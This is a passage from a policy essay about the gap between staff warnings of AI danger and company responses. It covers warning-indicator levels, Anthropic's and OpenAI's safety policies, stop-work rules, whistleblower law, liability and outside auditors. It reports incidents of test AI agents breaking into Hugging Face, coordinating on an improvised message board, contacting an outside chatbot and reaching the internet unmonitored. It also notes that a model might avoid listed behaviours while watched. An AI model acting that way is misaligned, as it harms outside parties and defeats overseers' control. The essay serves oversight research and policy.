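Staff and executives also have different things to lose. Shares give employees some stake in the company's lead, but many would report a danger that executives would rather keep quiet. If employees leak verifiable evidence without considering the company's lead, the leak reveals more about its progress than an official warning does. In the example, the rival would put the chance that the company is advanced at 60 percent instead of 50, and would accelerate every time. Executives could reasonably defend secrecy on these grounds, though the argument would also serve their own interests. They might also avoid tests whose results they would not want to publish, which the models do not allow for.

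The closest thing to a public example of staff concerns becoming company policy is a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so we can't tell whether staff persuaded their leaders or leaders persuaded their staff. The request also fits Gan's model well. A company that would lose by slowing down alone can sincerely want a way for everyone to slow down together, and supporting one doesn't put it behind its competitors in the meantime.

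### What would test these models

Ding's main prediction is that advanced companies withhold more of their evidence than others do. Testing this would require comparing public warnings with complete records of dangerous test results, which an outside evaluator would hold in confidence. If advanced companies published the same share of their findings as the others, the model would be wrong about them. A change from voluntary to compulsory reporting would provide another test, because rivals should react more strongly to reports that companies had to publish.

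Rivals' reactions are hard to measure. In February, OpenAI started a program that offered access to its cybersecurity models to help defenders. It gave more people access a week after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, which looks like a competitive response but may not have been one. Ding wants researchers to compare a rival's actions after a warning with its existing schedule, which outsiders seldom see, and to count only efforts to build more capable models as acceleration.

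Gan's model predicts that each company would use 50 percent of its computing for capability research if three companies were competing, 11 percent if there were two, and as much as it could if there were four. If one of the leading companies dropped out and the others did not slow down, competition between them would probably matter less than Gan thinks. Checking this would require figures on how companies divide their computing.

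Internal records could be used to test the idea that companies set their thresholds for acting on warnings too high. If fear of losing position is the cause, the records should show executives demanding stronger evidence of danger in the weeks after a rival's release than before it, even for warnings from the same staff about similar hazards. If executives demand the same evidence whether rivals are close or far behind, the cause is more likely to be inside the company.

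## Measures meant to get warnings answered

A measure that removes one cause of the warning–response gap may do nothing about the others. For example, an executive whose company would bear only a twentieth of the harm won't act just because a warning is clearer. Nor will the threat of a lawsuit make an executive respond to a warning they never saw.

### Agreeing on the signs in advance

Staff often write vague warnings because they can't agree on what a strange result means. Intelligence services try to settle this beforehand with a method called indications and warning. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving fuel forward or cancelling leave, and then watch for those signs.

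In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, proposed using this method for loss of control over AI, a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what a system does. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators: scheming, deception, manipulation, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and gradually drifting away from safe behavior. Documented evidence of any of these counts as an indication, and the indications together determine a warning level.

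| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that no longer work, and harm on a large scale |

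In IST's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

A shared list might have helped OpenAI in the spring of 2026, when one team saw test agents using an improvised message board but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know it mattered. IST's list includes coordination between AI systems that gets around human control. But the levels would have been hard to apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, yet they did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. An executive who wanted to continue could have argued for Level 1. Separate scores for where a behavior occurs and how much harm it does would avoid this ambiguity.

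The main danger of a list of warning signs is that people stop looking for anything else. In 1973 Israel had an informal list, known as "the Concept", and Egypt attacked without doing what was on it. A model that can recognize a test might also avoid the listed behaviors while someone is watching.

Indicators also don't ensure that anyone responds. In late July 1990 Charles Allen, the American intelligence officer responsible for warning, issued a formal "warning of war" that put the chance of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait at about 60 percent. Senior officials mostly believed Arab leaders who told them that Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and Iraq invaded on 2 August. IST wants its levels to help policymakers decide when to pause and intervene, but it leaves the specific measures for later publications.

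### Thresholds fixed beforehand

A safety framework can specify the response required at a given level of danger. This helps because executives choose the response before they know which launch it will delay or what a rival will be doing at the time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether such commitments last. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It says that version worked for its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. The policy led the company to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

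In February 2026, before its models had reached the more demanding levels, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because its test results were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The results of a longer laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

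Anthropic also said that the US government had come to favor competitiveness over safety, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest security standard "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision.

GovAI argues that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The old promise also had an escape clause for cases where competitors went ahead without similar protections. GovAI's researchers prefer an honest revision to a promise the company was unlikely to keep, but they worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible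 Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments".

Anthropic kept the commitment for the 2025 safeguards, which it says it could introduce "at reasonable costs", but rewrote the policy when it expected the next ones to cost far more. The incentive explanation predicts this. Anthropic replies that pausing alone may leave the lead to careless companies. Gan's model gives this reply only limited support, because a single company that slowed down still reduced the risk. But all the companies in the model are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument is about less careful rivals.

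Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, narrowed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Progress at a constant pace does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may continue instead of speeding up. That is a reasonable point, but the change also shows how a company can move a threshold as its models approach it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

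The new policy relies more on published goals that aren't binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of them, an automated way to find weaknesses in its filters, almost three months early. Such goals can lead to useful work, but Anthropic deliberately picks ones it thinks it can achieve.

Anthropic delayed a model in November even though no binding promise required it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. His statement identifies a person and a date, but not what progress would satisfy him.

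### A person who must answer

When no particular person has to answer a warning, everyone can put it off. A rule that requires a named person to answer by a set date prevents this, while still letting that person decide what the answer should be.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the law gives the transportation secretary 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why. Recipients of the board's recommendations have adopted roughly four in five of them. That is encouraging, but the board mostly writes after a crash, when the danger is no longer hypothetical, and we don't know how many recommendations they would have adopted without a deadline. An official can also meet the deadline with a letter that doesn't address the problem.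 An AI company would need a deadline of days, since several launches could happen within 90 days.

The person who answers a warning also needs enough standing to disagree with the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at about 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often.

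Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, measured by how far the bank's shares fell on their worst 5 percent of trading days.

The study doesn't prove that powerful risk officers caused the smaller losses. A cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for lasting differences between banks, but a new chief executive can change both the risk officer's power and the bank's lending at once.

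The result applies only partly to AI companies. A bank that lends badly loses its own money, and its risk officer has decades of data on loans that went wrong. An AI company's safety chief has much less data and often has to argue about harm to other people. Outsiders could still use the same measures of standing, by asking how a company's head of safety is paid compared with its head of product and whether that person can speak to the board alone. OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's safety advisers and can reject their recommendations.

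### Authority to stop work

Staff who can stop a test themselves don't have to persuade anyone first. This authority makes most sense when a stop is short and cheap. Suppose an hour's halt costs $100,000 and would avert $20 million of harm if the danger were real. The action threshold is then 0.5 percent, so the on-call engineer should stop the test if the chance of real danger is higher than that. A two-week pause costs far more, so that decision is better left to an executive.

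Stop-work authority fails if the people who have it don't recognize the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig were allowed to halt unsafe work, but nobody did so before the blowout of April 2010, which killed 11 people. The crew had explained away worrying results from a pressure test. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test after the alert in June.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new rules that deal with part of this problem. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model now passes through three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by employees, and release to the public. Before each move, a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards. The review before employee use is especially important because a model that employees are using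 can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A review held only before the public launch would come too late for a model that is dangerous inside the company.

OpenAI has also built a system that can stop any model running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself fails. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program.

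The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the agent. On 20 September, before the new rules, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that an agent was sending questions to an outside chatbot. A person began looking at the alert three minutes later, but the agent's work stopped only after two and a half hours. We don't know how much of that time went into deciding to stop it and how much into finding the off switch, and a faster switch would shorten only the second part.

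Another new rule, which matters more for the warning–response gap, stops work automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. Because OpenAI has already decided to stop in that case, nobody has to be convinced at the time. In July, such a rule would have ended the test about three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, if monitors had detected the agents' return to the internet. But automatic stops work only for dangers that someone has already thought to write a rule for.

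### Making the company prove its case

OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, the structured arguments for safety that Google DeepMind uses. Staff usually have to show that a model is dangerous in order to stop it, whereas a safety case requires the company to show that the model is safe enough to continue. The difference is greatest when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were, because a launch that would usually go ahead then has to wait.

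In September, OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Under the November rules, as 日本時事新聞 describes them, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The company still sets that standard and decides whether the evidence meets it.

The most serious objection to safety cases is that people can write them to justify decisions they have already made. In 2006 a British military plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A critic whose job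 is to find flaws in the argument would help, especially one the product team doesn't choose.

### Opening blocked channels

If a manager won't pass a warning on, an employee needs another way to deliver it. Anthropic's staff can report a breach of its policy to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, including those that turned out to be unfounded. The company also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version hides something important.

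Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, offer the best evidence that such channels are useful. They analyzed more than 1.2 million internal reports from employees of American public companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for businesses. Companies whose employees used the system more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. In a 2018 summary of the research, Stubben and Welch reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent lower settlements over three years.

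The reports may not have caused that difference. Employees speak up more readily at a well-run company, and such a company would probably face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The finding also concerns mostly familiar kinds of misconduct, such as harassment or false accounts, which a manager can recognize and a court can punish. With a new danger from an AI model, a manager may be unable to recognize it and a court may be unable to punish anyone for it. Even so, an AI company's board that hears of no safety reports in a quarter shouldn't take that as good news.

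### What the whistleblower laws cover

California and the European Union both protect some people who report dangers from AI. California does so through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The EU's AI Act extends an older whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
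| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | An actual or likely breach of the AI Act |
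| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable grounds to believe it |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or fix the problem | The company's internal channel or a public authority; the public only under certain conditions |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

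The law comes close to setting a deadline for answering warnings at developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who makes a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

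Lena, the engineer in the invented case about drug shortages, would probably have no protection under SB 53, because hospital supplies are not her job and copies of a model that order too much medicine are not doing any of the listed things. SB 53 also does not protect employees who talk to a newspaper or share information with an outside tester such as METR. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government, but some serious dangers are not illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that the company broke one may be protected even if the danger falls outside the definition.

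The EU rules protect more people, but only when they report breaches of the law. That still covers failures to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do both. Someone may go public if an authority has not acted in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. It is unclear how much the rules help employees outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco.

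Any protection that depends on a lawsuit also arrives late. An employee who wins after two years has still lost the job, and the AI model has long since launched. Both laws do have the advantage of directing warnings first to people who can keep them secret. This may matter because, in Ding's model, rewards for public warnings can prompt rivals to speed up.

### Liability

Executives who believe a warning are more likely to act on it if they would have to pay for the harm. In the earlier example of the delayed project, if courts raised the decision-maker's share of the loss from 25 to 60 percent, the private threshold for acting would fall from 40 to about 17 percent, and the decision-maker would then have reason to act on a warning of a 20 percent chance of harm.

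Current law gives AI companies only a limited incentive to act on warnings. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while postponing Lena's launch would have cost $60 million. A revised EU directive makes software producers, including AI developers, liable for injuries and property damage caused by defective products, even when they weren't careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though courts can presume either in difficult cases.

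Liability can also discourage warnings, because a written warning that something could cause a shortage is the kind of evidence a plaintiff's lawyer looks for. Executives may therefore prefer to hear bad news by telephone, or not at all. A law could reduce this problem by treating a prompt, reasoned answer to a warning as a partial defence, and missing records as evidence against the company.

Investors may punish caution less than executives fear. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have taken the delay as a sign that the model was very good.

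### Outside auditors

An auditor can tell the board or the public about a warning, which makes it riskier for executives to ignore. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to use auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for settling what they should check. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline is more likely to be embarrassed than punished.

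Who chooses and pays auditors strongly affects how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this in an experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Normally the factories picked and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

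Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the bank study or the hotline study. What it shows about auditors' incentives should also apply to AI companies. But judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and few organizations can do it, so there isn't yet a large pool of interchangeable auditors.

OpenAI's first attempt shows how restricted access can limit an audit. In September Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read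 the company's Slack.

Apollo Research has said that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes the arrangement much less useful to an employee whose manager has suppressed a warning. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

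Auditors could also check directly whether a company answers its warnings. They might pick 20 at random from its records and look for a reasoned reply to each from someone with authority to act. If the company had ignored one warning in five, the auditors would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one without a reply. The check depends on written warnings, so it would work badly at a company where employees raise concerns by phone because they fear lawsuits.
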